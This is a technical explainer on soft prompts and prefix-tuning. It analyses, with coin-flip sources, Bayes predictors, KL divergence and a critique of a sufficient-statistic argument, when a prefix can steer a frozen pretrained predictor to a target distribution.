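# Limits of soft prompting: when a prefix can steer a pretrained sequence predictor to a target distribution

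## Soft prompts, pretrained predictors and target distributions

A soft prompt is a short sequence of trained vectors placed before a pretrained language model's input to change its predictions without changing its weights. The technique dates from 2021 and is one of several methods for adapting one large model to many tasks without keeping a separate copy for each. A soft prompt often contains only a few thousand numbers, compared with billions of weights in the model. It is less clear whether something so small can make a model a good predictor for any task, or only for tasks that pretraining has in some way prepared it for. The clearest work on this question uses very small models and very simple data, mostly coin flips, because the ideal prediction is then easy to calculate and compare with the prompted model's.

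### How a language model predicts

A language model is a sequence predictor. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for each possible next token. Tokens are the units of the model's vocabulary, usually words or pieces of words. A coin-flip model needs only two, heads and tails. An embedding table converts each token into a vector, and a stack of layers then transforms these vectors. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer contains an attention step that mixes a weighted average of vectors from other positions into the vector at each position. A readout converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. The model's internal state is everything it carries forward from the tokens already read.

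Training adjusts the weights to reduce log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Over a sequence $x_{1:N}$ the losses add up:

$$\mathcal{L}_\theta(x_{1:N}) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(x_n \mid x_{<n})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the predictor with weights $\theta$, and $x_{<n}$ is all the tokens before the $n$-th. With natural logarithms, the loss is in nats. A model that gives heads and tails equal probability has a loss of 0.69 nats on every coin flip. A model that gives probability 0.9 to the side that lands has a loss of 0.11 nats, and one that gives it 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. The probabilities along a sequence multiply, so the summed loss is the negative log probability of the whole sequence. Log loss therefore scores a model on entire sequences as well as individual predictions.

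### Where each kind of prompt acts

The model takes in a row of tokens and passes it through the embedding table, then the layers, then the readout. Methods for adapting the model differ in where they intervene in this process.

A hard prompt is a prefix of ordinary tokens, such as a written instruction or a few worked examples, that passes through the embedding table like any other text. LLaMA-7B, one of the models examined in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024), has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows more than $10^{22}$ different five-token prompts. Gradient descent, the usual training method, cannot search these prompts directly because it works in small steps and tokens are discrete. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, presents soft prompts as a way to turn the discrete search into a continuous one.

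A soft prompt is added to the input after the embedding lookup. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) dropped the requirement that prompt vectors come from the embedding table. Their method places a matrix $P_e$ of prompt vectors before the embedded input $X_e$, which has one row per token, and feeds $[P_e; X_e]$ through the frozen model. Training changes only $P_e$. For their largest model, a T5 with 11 billion weights, a prompt of five vectors has 20,480 trainable parameters.

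A layer-wise prefix supplies trained vectors at every layer, from the embeddings to the top, in place of the activations the frozen model would otherwise compute at the prefix positions. Later positions attend to these vectors as if to real tokens. Li and Liang (2021) had published this method three months earlier in *Prefix-Tuning*. Their name for it, "prefix-tuning", has caused some confusion because other authors apply it to prefixes of every kind.

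Weight tuning changes the model's weights and leaves the input unchanged. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that keeps each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds the product of two thin trained matrices to it, giving $W_0 + BA$. The rank of that product is roughly the number of independent directions in which it can change the layer's output. It can be as low as one or two even where the full matrix has rank 12,288.

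Prefixes differ from weight tuning in where they make the change, not in how many parameters they train. On GPT-3, LoRA can train as little as 0.01% of the model's weight count, less than the 0.1% that Li and Liang's prefix used on the much smaller GPT-2. Once training ends, $BA$ can be merged into $W_0$, which produces a different function from inputs to outputs. A prefix, as Lester and colleagues put it, leaves the function fixed and adds new inputs for it to work on.

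Petrov and colleagues describe a strict order of power among prefixes. Any hard prompt is also a soft prompt whose vectors equal the embeddings of its tokens. Any soft prompt is also a layer-wise prefix whose deeper vectors are set to whatever the model would have computed at those positions. Neither statement holds in reverse.

How much the order matters in practice depends on the model. Li and Liang had GPT-2 write restaurant descriptions from tables of facts and scored the output with BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written references. The layer-wise prefix scored 69.7, full fine-tuning 68.2, and a soft prompt of ten vectors only 62.2. They concluded that the embedding level alone was not expressive enough. Lester and colleagues found that on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tests, soft prompts trailed full fine-tuning on small T5 models but matched it at 11 billion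 weights. Neither result settles what a prefix can do in principle, because the benchmark tasks somewhat resemble the pretraining text and the method might perform differently on tasks quite unlike it.

### Tasks, mixtures and three coins

To ask that question exactly, one needs an exact notion of a job. In the work that takes this route, a task is one fixed source of sequences, such as a coin with a given bias. Write $P(x_{1:N} \mid \tau)$ for the probability that task $\tau$ produces the sequence $x_{1:N}$. A task distribution $P(\tau)$ gives the probability of drawing each task, with one draw per sequence. Together they induce a distribution over sequences, the mixture

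$$\xi(x_{1:N}) = \int P(x_{1:N} \mid \tau)\, P(\tau)\, d\tau .$$

For ordinary text, $\tau$ would stand for whatever shapes a document as a whole. *Why Is Prompting Hard?* (Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) gives the author's field, style and sentiment as examples. Nobody can write down the distribution of $\tau$ for ordinary text, which is the reason for working with coins.

Three coin sources come from the experiments in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025). A coin's bias is its probability of heads.

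- The random coin has a bias drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. This is the source on which the authors pretrained their networks.
- The single coin always has bias 0.2.
- The two-coin mixture uses a coin of bias 0.2 or a coin of bias 0.8, each with probability one half.

In every case, the same coin is used for the whole sequence. In the two-coin mixture, earlier flips therefore carry information about the coin, and so about later flips. The probability of two heads in a row is $\tfrac12(0.2^2 + 0.8^2) = 0.34$. If a coin were drawn again before each flip, the mixture would be indistinguishable from a fair coin, and that probability would be 0.25.

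The Bayes predictor puts that information to use. It averages the predictions of all tasks, weighting each task by its probability given the tokens seen so far:

$$\xi(x_n \mid x_{<n}) = \int P(x_n \mid x_{<n}, \tau)\, P(\tau \mid x_{<n})\, d\tau$$

By Bayes' rule, each weight $P(\tau \mid x_{<n})$ is proportional to the task's prior probability times the probability the task gave to the data. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang et al., 2019) points out that the mixture adapts because its weights change with every token, even though it is written like a static average. No predictor without access to the true task has a lower expected log loss than this mixture. Networks pretrained on such data tend towards the same predictions because of their training objective.

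For the coins the formulas are short. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the Bayes predictors give these probabilities of heads on the next flip:

| Source | Probability of heads | No flips yet | After one head | After 2 heads, 8 tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random coin | $(h+1)/(h+t+2)$ | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Single coin | $0.2$ | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Two-coin mixture | $0.2 + 0.6/(1+4^{\,t-h})$ | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.20 |

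The formula for the random coin is Laplace's rule, a textbook result. Its prediction moves towards the observed share of heads but keeps changing with each flip. In the two-coin mixture, the prediction depends only on the difference between the numbers of tails and heads, and a difference of six is enough to put nearly all the probability on one coin. The single coin's bias is already known, so its prediction stays the same whatever the earlier flips were.

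### Divergence and regret

Two quantities measure how far a predictor falls short, and they differ in the standard of comparison. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares a predictor $\pi$ with the Bayes predictor for the source:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\!\left[-\log \pi(x_{1:N})\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\!\left[-\log \xi(x_{1:N})\right]$$

This is the expected extra log loss from using $\pi$ instead of $\xi$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two assign the same probability to every sequence.

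Regret, a stricter standard, is the expected extra log loss compared with a predictor that is given the true task, such as one that always gives 0.8 when the coin of bias 0.8 is in use. Even a Bayes predictor has some regret on the two-coin mixture, because it needs a few flips to tell the coins apart. Ortega and colleagues cite a bound showing that, over a sequence of any length, this regret cannot exceed the negative log of the true task's prior probability, here $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. Any predictor's regret is the sum of the Bayes predictor's regret, which is unavoidable, and its own KL divergence from the Bayes predictor. On the single coin, the unavoidable part is zero. A model pretrained on the random coin starts at 0.50 when it should give 0.20, which adds an expected 0.19 nats of regret on the first flip alone.

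### What makes a prefix optimal

Suppose a model has been through pretraining on one mixture, $\xi^{\mathrm{Pre}}$, and the aim is to make it predict well on another, $\xi^{\mathrm{Target}}$. The weights $\theta$ stay frozen. The only thing left to choose is a prefix $s_{1:L}$ of length $L$, and the best choice minimizes the expected log loss on target sequences that follow it:

$$\min_{s_{1:L} \in \mathcal{S}^L} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi^{\mathrm{Target}}}\!\left[-\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(x_n \mid s_{1:L},\, x_{<n})\right]$$

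In practice, an average over sampled sequences replaces the expectation. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the values allowed at each position of the prefix. Genewein and colleagues compare four choices and call them all "prefix-tuning", though none is a layer-wise prefix in Li and Liang's sense. A hard prompt allows only tokens, so a prefix of six coin flips has 64 candidates, few enough to try them all. A "simplex" prefix also allows blends, such as a token that is 30% heads and 70% tails. A "real" prefix allows any pair of numbers in place of the two that encode a token. Both of these still pass through the embedding step, which in their models is a linear map from two dimensions to 128, so the resulting vectors stay in a two-dimensional plane within the embedding space. Soft prompts skip that step and can use all 128 dimensions.

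The loss in this objective has a constant lower bound, the expected loss of the target's own Bayes predictor. The prefixed model's loss exceeds this bound by the KL divergence between the target distribution and the distribution that the prefixed model assigns to sequences. A prefix is optimal when that divergence is zero or, in any real network, negligible. After an optimal prefix, the frozen model must therefore predict as the target's Bayes predictor would after every sequence of tokens that the target can produce.

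Matching a target distribution is a much stronger demand than giving one good answer. To match the two-coin mixture, the prefixed model must give heads a probability of 0.50 on the first flip, then 0.68 after a head or 0.32 after a tail, and approach 0.2 or 0.8 as the flips accumulate. A prefix that fixed the prediction at one half would be right about the first flip and wrong about nearly every later one. Short tests can miss a failure. Over the first two flips, the Bayes predictor for the random coin diverges from the two-coin mixture by less than a thousandth of a nat, but by the tenth flip the gap is clear, as the last column of the table shows.

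"Optimal" also has a weaker sense. Wenliang and colleagues call a hard prompt optimal when it has the lowest loss of all prompts up to a given length, and they distinguish the prompt that is best for the full target distribution from the one that looks best on a finite sample. Such a prompt always exists, but the predictor it produces may still be far from the target's Bayes predictor. The prompt also may not resemble sequences from the target. For an ideal predictor pretrained on an even mixture of coins with bias 0.2 and 0.7, the best prompt for the coin of bias 0.7 is all heads, because heads are the strongest evidence against the other coin. A prompt with 70% heads looks more like the target's output but has a higher loss.

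### The question of reach

Researchers developed soft prompts and layer-wise prefixes in 2021 because hand-written prompts for GPT-3 had to fit into a limited context and performed much worse than fine-tuning. Lester and colleagues noted that prompted GPT-3 scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE, while a fine-tuned T5 one-sixteenth its size scored 89.3. The new methods closed much of that gap while training few parameters, and for some years most research focused on improving their performance.

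In May 2025, Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked when a prefix can make a pretrained predictor Bayes-optimal, or nearly so, on a target distribution. They argued that the model's internal state after the prefix must be a sufficient statistic for the target, meaning that it keeps everything relevant to predicting later tokens. A prefix can set this state, but the frozen weights determine how each new token updates it and how the readout converts it into probabilities. For a model pretrained on the random coin, the single coin and the two-coin mixture both allow a definite test because they are simple targets with known ideal predictors.

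## The sufficient-statistic argument, premise by premise

Genewein and colleagues state their sufficient-statistic condition in one sentence, without a proof or the steps behind it, and add the proviso that the prefix must not make the model's later internal dynamics diverge. "Sufficient statistic" has three related, exact meanings in statistics, and it is not obvious that any of them fits a prefix. The four-premise argument below is a reconstruction, and the calculations that test it are not in their paper.

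### Three senses of sufficiency

Ronald Fisher introduced the classical notion in 1920. Take data $x$ from a distribution with an unknown parameter $\theta$. A statistic $T(x)$ is any function of the data. It is sufficient for $\theta$ if the distribution of $x$ given $T(x)$ does not depend on $\theta$, so that someone who already knows $T(x)$ learns nothing more about $\theta$ from the full data. The factorization criterion gives a quicker test. $T$ is sufficient exactly when the likelihood splits into two factors,

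$$p(x \mid \theta) = g(T(x), \theta)\, k(x),$$

where $\theta$ and the data meet only through $T$.

A sequence of coin flips with $h$ heads and $t$ tails has probability $\theta^h(1-\theta)^t$, where $\theta$ is the coin's bias. The formula depends on the sequence only through $h$ and $t$, so by this test the two counts are sufficient (with $k(x) = 1$). This also follows from the definition. If three flips contain exactly one head, that head is equally likely to be in any of the three positions, whatever the bias. The result of the last flip alone is not sufficient, because the earlier flips also provide information about $\theta$.

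In the Bayesian sense, which adds a prior over $\theta$, a statistic $T$ is sufficient if it gives the same posterior as the full data, $p(\theta \mid x) = p(\theta \mid T(x))$. Classical sufficiency guarantees this for every prior, but a particular prior may allow a shorter summary. In the two-coin mixture, the odds in favour of the coin of bias 0.8 are $4^{h-t}$ to 1, so only the difference between the counts matters. Three heads and one tail give the same posterior as twelve heads and ten tails. For the random coin, however, the Bayes predictor gives heads a probability of 0.67 after the first sequence and 0.54 after the second.

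The predictive sense drops the parameter. A statistic is predictive sufficient if

$$p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n}) = p(x_{n+1} \mid T(x_{1:n})).$$

*What Should Embeddings Embed?* (Zhang, Li and Griffiths, 2024) applies this version to language models. There, the statistic is the model's embedding of the sequence so far, and the final layers compute the prediction from it. If the predictions are perfect, the embedding must be predictive sufficient. If the data are also exchangeable, meaning that reordering a sequence does not change its probability, the embedding must be sufficient in the classical sense too.

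Zhang and colleagues tested this on small transformers trained on synthetic sources, including a coin with a random bias. Linear probes fitted to the embeddings recovered the sufficient statistics, even on data from a shifted prior. On a Gaussian source, they also checked whether the network had merely stored the sequence. A probe on the tenth token's embedding recovered the tenth value perfectly but the nine earlier values only roughly.

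For the prefix problem, a definition that stops at the next token is too weak. The random-coin predictor gives heads a probability of 0.5 after no flips, after one head and one tail, and after five of each. The number 0.5 is all that the next prediction needs in each case. But one more head moves the prediction to 0.667, 0.600 and 0.538 respectively, and a state that held only the number 0.5 could not produce all three. Matching whole sequences requires a summary that is sufficient for the entire future:

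$$P(x_{n+1:N} \mid x_{1:n}) = P(x_{n+1:N} \mid T(x_{1:n})).$$

A summary of the past is sufficient for prediction if it determines the next prediction and can be updated using only its current value and the next token. Ortega and colleagues describe trained predictors with memory as a fixed function that takes the latest token and the old memory and returns a prediction and a new memory, where the memory acts as a sufficient statistic of the whole past. For a coin of unknown bias, the smallest such machine has one state for each pair of head and tail counts, so a head followed by a tail leads to the same state as a tail followed by a head. Training does not enforce this minimum, so a network may store more than it needs, and two training runs can produce different machines.

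### The argument in four premises

Write $U$ for the model's state-update function and $R$ for its readout. A model in state $m$ that reads the token $x$ moves to the state $U(m, x)$, and $R(m)$ is its distribution over the next token. Let $\sigma$ be the state in which a prefix leaves the model. The argument is then:

1. The frozen model's later behaviour depends on the prefix only through $\sigma$.
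2. An optimal prefix makes every later conditional probability match the target's.
3. So $\sigma$ must hold everything that the target's future requires, and $U$ must keep the state in step with the target as tokens arrive.
4. A prefix chooses $\sigma$ and nothing else. $U$ and $R$ are the same for every prefix.

It follows that a prefix can reach exactly those targets that the model generates from some reachable state. Starting from $\sigma_0 = \sigma$ and moving by $\sigma_n = U(\sigma_{n-1}, x_n)$, the model assigns a sequence the probability

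$$q_\sigma(x_{1:N}) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} R(\sigma_{n-1})(x_n).$$

An optimal prefix exists if and only if $q_\sigma = \xi^{\mathrm{Target}}$ for some $\sigma$ that an allowed prefix can produce.

The premise about the state is true by definition if "state" covers everything the model carries forward. Genewein and colleagues experiment on an LSTM and a transformer. The LSTM, a recurrent network, carries forward two vectors of 128 numbers each, however long the prefix is. A transformer stores keys and values, the vectors that later positions attend to, for every position it has read, so its state grows with the prefix. Its state also includes the number of positions read, because the network encodes position. Genewein and colleagues' plots of the transformer's "internal state" show the output of its attention step. That output is reasonable to examine, but the model doesn't carry it forward, so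 the premise would be false if "state" meant only that output.

The demand that every conditional probability match comes from the chain rule for KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi^{\mathrm{Target}} \,\|\, q_\sigma) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{x_{<n} \sim \xi^{\mathrm{Target}}}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\xi^{\mathrm{Target}}(\cdot \mid x_{<n}) \,\big\|\, R(\sigma_{n-1})\big) \Big]$$

No term can be negative, so the total is zero only if every prediction is correct after every history the target can produce. Other histories have zero weight, so if a target never produces two tails in a row, the prefixed model can predict anything after two tails without changing the total.

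The third premise is a strong requirement on $\sigma$ and $U$ together. The state after the prefix has to lead to the right first prediction, the right second prediction after each possible first token, and so on for every possible continuation. If two histories require different future predictions, the frozen update must take the model to two different states.

The clause about dynamics also belongs here, and Genewein and colleagues seem to mean stability by it. Trained prefix vectors are unlike anything in the network's pretraining data, and they could push it into states from which its update goes wrong. Genewein and colleagues report that this did not happen when they tuned prefixes for the single coin. The worry is still fair. Ortega and colleagues warn that when a pairing of state and input never occurred in training, the accuracy of the transition depends on how well the network generalizes,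 and that this is especially true for sequences longer than those it trained on. A state that only a soft prefix can produce never occurred in training, so the warning applies to it.

The argument requires the model's predictions to keep matching the target's throughout the sequence, which stability does not guarantee. An ideal random-coin predictor reading flips from the two-coin mixture is perfectly stable, but its predictions are wrong for that source. A match can also fail later in a sequence. In one of the paper's experiments, a soft prompt brought an untrained transformer close to the ideal predictor over the 50 flips used for tuning, but performance fell off rapidly on longer sequences.

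The last premise holds for transformers too. The keys and values of the prefix stay in memory, where every later token can attend to them, so the prefix can influence each later step, but these vectors are part of the state. A fixed update can also treat the same token differently depending on the state, just as a computer with fixed circuits behaves differently depending on the program in its memory. Genewein and colleagues construct a theoretical predictor that interprets its prefix as a program for computing a prior and can then match any mixture of coins with a computable prior. All four premises are true of that predictor as well, so they set no limit by themselves. Any limit has to come from the particular $U$ and $R$ that pretraining has produced, together with the kind and length of prefix allowed.

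### How many targets a prefix could reach

Part of the limit comes from how few distinct states hard prompts can reach. An ideal random-coin predictor responds only to the number of heads and tails, so the 64 hard prompts of six coin flips lead it to just seven states and seven sequence distributions. Wenliang and colleagues treat prompts with the same counts as equivalent to shorten their search for the best prompts, but note that standard neural networks are unlikely to share this equivalence exactly.

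A soft prompt of six 128-dimensional vectors has 768 adjustable numbers. A distribution over sequences of ten flips has $2^{10} - 1 = 1{,}023$ free probabilities. A network built from smooth operations cannot cover a space of 1,023 dimensions by varying 768 numbers, so it can exactly match almost none of the possible targets of that length, though it might still come close to many of them. Lengthening the prefix stops helping the LSTM past a certain point because its state has only 256 numbers.

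Mixtures of coins require far fewer parameters. The order of the flips does not matter, so the distribution over 50 flips is determined by the probabilities of the 51 possible head counts. These sum to 1, which leaves at most 50 free numbers. A soft prompt of six vectors has more than enough parameters for this, so if it cannot reach such a target, the cause must lie in $U$ and $R$.

*Why Do Pretrained Language Models Help in Downstream Tasks?* (Wei, Xie and Ma, 2022) gives a case in which the reachable states can be worked out. Its text source is a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between hidden states and emits a token from each. A matrix $A$ holds the probabilities of moving between states, and a matrix $W$ holds the probabilities of each token in each state. The paper assumes that the pretrained model predicts this source exactly, in effect by tracking the probability of each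 hidden state.

The next premise treats a soft prompt as an invented token with its own vector $u$, which gives the probability that each hidden state would emit it. Reading the prompt multiplies the probability of each hidden state by its entry in $u$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. The matrix $A$ then carries these probabilities forward one step, as it would after any token. The prompt can rule out hidden states or change their probabilities, but it cannot change $A$ or $W$. One step after the prompt, the reachable distributions over hidden states are therefore exactly the weighted averages of the columns of $A$.

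Wei and colleagues prove sufficient conditions for a linear classifier on the model's outputs to recover a label. Without a prompt, their proof needs all the columns of $W$ to be linearly independent, which is impossible if there are more hidden states than tokens. With a prompt, only the columns for the hidden states that matter to the label have to be independent, because the prompt can remove the others. Recovering a label is much easier than matching a distribution over sequences, and the theorem also relies on a newly trained classifier, which an ordinary prefix does not have.

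### Three sources that begin alike

The demand for a match at every step is easiest to see with sources that agree on the first flip. A fair coin, the random coin and the two-coin mixture all give heads a probability of 0.5 at the start. Their Bayes predictors then go separate ways:

| Flips so far | Fair coin | Random coin | Two-coin mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| One head | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.680 |
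| Two heads | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.765 |
| Ten heads | 0.500 | 0.917 | 0.800 |
| Head, tail | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Head, tail, head | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.680 |

If the model predicts 0.5 after a prefix, its prediction for the first flip is correct for all three sources, but the prefix may not be optimal for any of them. After one head, the correct prediction for the fair coin already differs from those for the other two sources. The predictions for the random coin and the mixture are still close after two heads but clearly different after ten. With more heads, the prediction for the random coin keeps rising towards 1 because its bias could be close to 1, while the prediction for the mixture never exceeds 0.8 because none of its coins has a higher bias.

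The last two rows show why the update matters as much as the starting state. After a head and a tail, all three predictors are at 0.5. The mixture's predictor has also returned to its starting state, so one more head moves it to 0.68, as the first head did. The random coin's predictor is in a new state because a head and a tail are evidence against extreme biases, so the next head moves it only to 0.60. The fair coin's predictor doesn't have to track the flips, the mixture's has to track only the difference between the numbers of heads and tails, and the random coin's has to track both counts.

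To turn a random-coin model into a predictor for the mixture, a prefix would have to put the model in a state from which a head and a tail cancel out completely, no matter how many such pairs follow. But to predict its own source, the model needs an update in which each further flip, heads or tails, adds to the total and makes later flips count for less.

### Why "sufficient" is the wrong word

In the classical sense, a sufficient statistic is a function of data from a source with an unknown parameter. Whoever tunes a prefix already has samples from the target, and then uses the same prefix every time. A constant carries no information about an unknown parameter, so the classical definition does not apply to a tuned prefix.

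One could reply that the prefix carries information about which target is meant. Wenliang and colleagues make this idea precise, and their result shows what is missing from it. They consider a prompting strategy, a rule $\nu$ that assigns a prompt $s$ to each task in the pretraining distribution. Under this rule, prompts and the sequences that follow them have a joint distribution $p^\nu$. The quantity to maximize is

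$$\mathrm{MI}_{p^\nu}(s; x) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big( p^\nu(x \mid s) \,\big\|\, \pi(x \mid s) \big) \Big],$$

where $\pi$ is the frozen predictor. The mutual information $\mathrm{MI}$ measures how much the prompt reveals about the sequence to someone who knows the rule. The divergence measures how far the frozen predictor is from drawing the same conclusion. Wenliang and colleagues describe the definition as heuristic, and they show that it is a rearrangement of the expected log-likelihood, so maximizing it means choosing the prompt with the lowest log loss for each task. Its value is in keeping the two parts separate.

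A code can identify the target perfectly and still fail to steer the predictor to it. Suppose two people agree that three heads stand for the two-coin mixture and three tails for a fair coin. Either of them can tell the target from the prompt with certainty. The random-coin predictor has no access to the agreement, so it treats the prompts as coin flips. It gives heads a probability of 0.8 after three heads and 0.2 after three tails, when the right first prediction for both targets is 0.5.

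The argument can be read more charitably as a claim about the states that follow a fixed prefix. The state after the prefix and $n$ target tokens is a function of those tokens, so it can be a sufficient statistic in the proper sense. If the prefix is optimal, the state must be one, because the reasoning of Zhang and colleagues applies to the prefixed model as it does to any perfect predictor.

But this condition is far too easy to meet. The counts of heads and tails are sufficient for a coin's bias under every prior, so an ideal random-coin model that keeps them has a sufficient statistic for the two-coin mixture before it receives any prefix. The mixture's next prediction can be computed from the difference between the counts. The model nevertheless assigns probability 0.917 to another head after ten heads, because its readout applies Laplace's rule. Similarly, if a probe can recover a quantity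 from a network's state, the state contains that information, but the frozen readout may use it in a way that is wrong for the target.

The argument requires that, starting from $\sigma$, the frozen update $U$ and readout $R$ together turn every target history into the target's own prediction. Information in the state is only part of this condition, because the readout must also decode it into that prediction.

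This affects what a soft prefix can reach. Two ideal predictors for the random coin could compute their predictions differently. One keeps the two counts and applies Laplace's rule. The other keeps a very long list of possible biases with a weight for each. After each flip, it multiplies each weight by the probability of that flip under the corresponding bias, then predicts with the weighted average. Their predictions are practically the same after every sequence of flips, so we couldn't distinguish them with any hard prompt.

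Suppose a soft prefix could set each predictor's memory to any values. In the predictor with the list, it could put half the weight on 0.2 and half on 0.8, and from then on the model would be the Bayes predictor for the two-coin mixture. The invented token does this in the model that Wei and colleagues analyse. No setting of the counts would turn the other predictor into the Bayes predictor for that mixture, because a long enough run of heads moves its prediction towards 1 from any starting point.

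The pretraining distribution therefore determines what hard prompts can do to an ideal predictor, since they can only condition it on more flips. What soft prefixes can do also depends on which of many possible machines the network has learned, and we cannot infer that from the sufficient-statistic condition.

### Approximate matches and short sequences

A trained network can't be expected to match the target distribution exactly. Even an ideal random-coin predictor given a hard prompt for the single coin can't do so, because its predictions follow Laplace's rule and still change slightly with every new flip, however long the prompt. Genewein and colleagues therefore refer to near-optimality and write their conditions as approximate equalities, without specifying a threshold.

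One way to make this definite is to fix a length $N$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and to ask for a reachable state with

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\xi^{\mathrm{Target}}_{1:N} \,\big\|\, q_\sigma\big) \le \varepsilon .$$

By Pinsker's inequality, a tolerance of 0.01 nats ensures that the probabilities the model and the target give to any event in those $N$ tokens differ by at most about 0.07. This tolerance lets the state merge histories whose futures differ only slightly, or histories that the target seldom produces. For example, about 5% of sequences from the two-coin mixture begin with ten heads. The random-coin predictor's error at that point is 0.066 nats, but it adds less than 0.004 nats to the average over all sequences.

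The choice of $N$ can matter more than the choice of $\varepsilon$. For the random-coin predictor with no prefix and the two-coin mixture as target, the divergence is easy to calculate, because sequences with the same number of heads are equally likely under both sources. The divergence between sequences therefore equals the divergence between head counts. The random coin makes every count from 0 to $N$ equally likely, which gives

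$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log(N+1) - H(K),$$

where $H(K)$ is the entropy of the number of heads under the mixture.

| Number of flips | Divergence from the two-coin mixture (nats) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0004 |
| 10 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 0.78 |
| 200 | 1.46 |

Without any prefix, the model is nearly optimal over two flips, but the divergence grows roughly as half the logarithm of the sequence length, so it eventually exceeds any fixed tolerance.

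Tuning the starting state can make a predictor match the target exactly over a short sequence. Suppose a soft prefix could set the two-count predictor's counts to fractions, and that it starts with minus one ninth of a head and minus one ninth of a tail, which no real sequence of flips could produce. Laplace's rule then gives heads a probability of 0.5 at first, 0.68 after one head, 0.765 after two heads, and 0.5 after one of each. The two-coin mixture makes exactly the same predictions, and by symmetry the two also agree after tails. Over three flips, the divergence is therefore zero and the prefix is optimal in the full sense. The match fails on the fourth flip, since after three heads the model predicts 0.814 and the mixture 0.791. After ten heads, the model predicts 0.925 and the mixture 0.800.

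A claim that a prefix is optimal therefore needs to include a sequence length. Genewein and colleagues tuned their prefixes on sequences of 50 flips and evaluated them on sequences of 200. The tuning objective doesn't include predictions after the fiftieth flip, so the remaining 150 flips test whether the update keeps tracking the target beyond the length used for tuning.

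## What pretraining fixes: the update rule and the readout

Whether a frozen update rule can track a new target depends on how pretraining shaped it. Pretraining on many tasks minimizes log loss, and the unique minimizer is the Bayes predictor for the pretraining mixture. A network close to this predictor behaves as if it updated by Bayes' rule after each token, with the pretraining task distribution as its prior.

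### Why log loss leads to the Bayes predictor

Each pretraining step draws tasks, draws a sequence from each, and adjusts the weights to lower the log loss on those sequences. The loss makes no reference to the tasks. Averaged over both draws, and writing $x$ for a whole sequence, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \mid \tau}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(x)\big] = -\sum_x \Big(\int P(x \mid \tau)P(\tau)\,d\tau\Big)\log \pi_\theta(x) = -\sum_x \xi(x)\log \pi_\theta(x).$$

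The integral is the mixture $\xi$, so training on many tasks is the same problem as training on one source that emits whole sequences with probability $\xi(x)$. The loss then splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_x \xi(x)\log \pi_\theta(x) = H(\xi) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

The entropy $H(\xi)$ does not depend on the weights, so training can reduce only the divergence. To see where the divergence reaches its minimum, use the inequality $\log u \le u - 1$, which is an equality only at $u = 1$. Summing over the sequences that $\xi$ can produce,

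$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \sum_x \xi(x)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\xi(x)} \le \sum_x \pi_\theta(x) - \sum_x \xi(x) \le 0.$$

The excess loss is therefore zero only if the network gives every sequence the same probability as the mixture does. The network's next-token predictions must then equal the Bayes predictor's after every history that pretraining can produce.

The random coin shows how this happens without any explicit inference. Half of all pretraining sequences begin with a head. Coins with a higher bias toward heads supply more of these sequences, so two thirds of these sequences continue with a second head. If the network gives heads probability $p$ after one head, its expected loss at that point is $-\tfrac23\log p - \tfrac13\log(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = \tfrac23$. This is also the Bayes predictor's probability, and the network learns it without being given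 any coin's bias.

*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang et al., 2023) proves that a model without memory, whose predictions ignore earlier tokens, cannot in general approximate the mixture, however flexible it is otherwise. On the random coin, such a model can do no better than predict 0.5 on every flip.

### What the derivation assumes

According to the same paper, for a trained network to behave like the Bayes predictor, some setting of its weights must represent that predictor, and training must find that setting. The derivation doesn't guarantee either condition, because it only identifies the best possible solution.

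The divergence also weights each history by how often pretraining produces it, so errors on rare histories add little to the total and errors on impossible ones add nothing. In their 2025 coin experiments, Genewein and colleagues pretrained on 256,000 sequences of 100 flips, so the loss did not directly constrain the network's prediction for the 101st flip or its response to an input vector that encodes neither heads nor tails.

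Even within the pretraining distribution, most long histories never appear in training. The random coin produces the strictly alternating sequence of 100 flips, starting with a head, about once in $10^{31}$ draws. If the network predicts well after that sequence, it has generalized from other sequences with similar counts of heads and tails.

### The coin predictor as a machine

For the random coin, the ideal readout is Laplace's rule, which comes from averaging over the uniform prior on the bias $\theta$:

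$$\frac{\int_0^1 \theta^{h+1}(1-\theta)^t\,d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^{h}(1-\theta)^t\,d\theta} = \frac{h+1}{h+t+2},$$

where $h$ and $t$ count the heads and tails so far. This pair is the whole state, and each flip adds one to the matching count.

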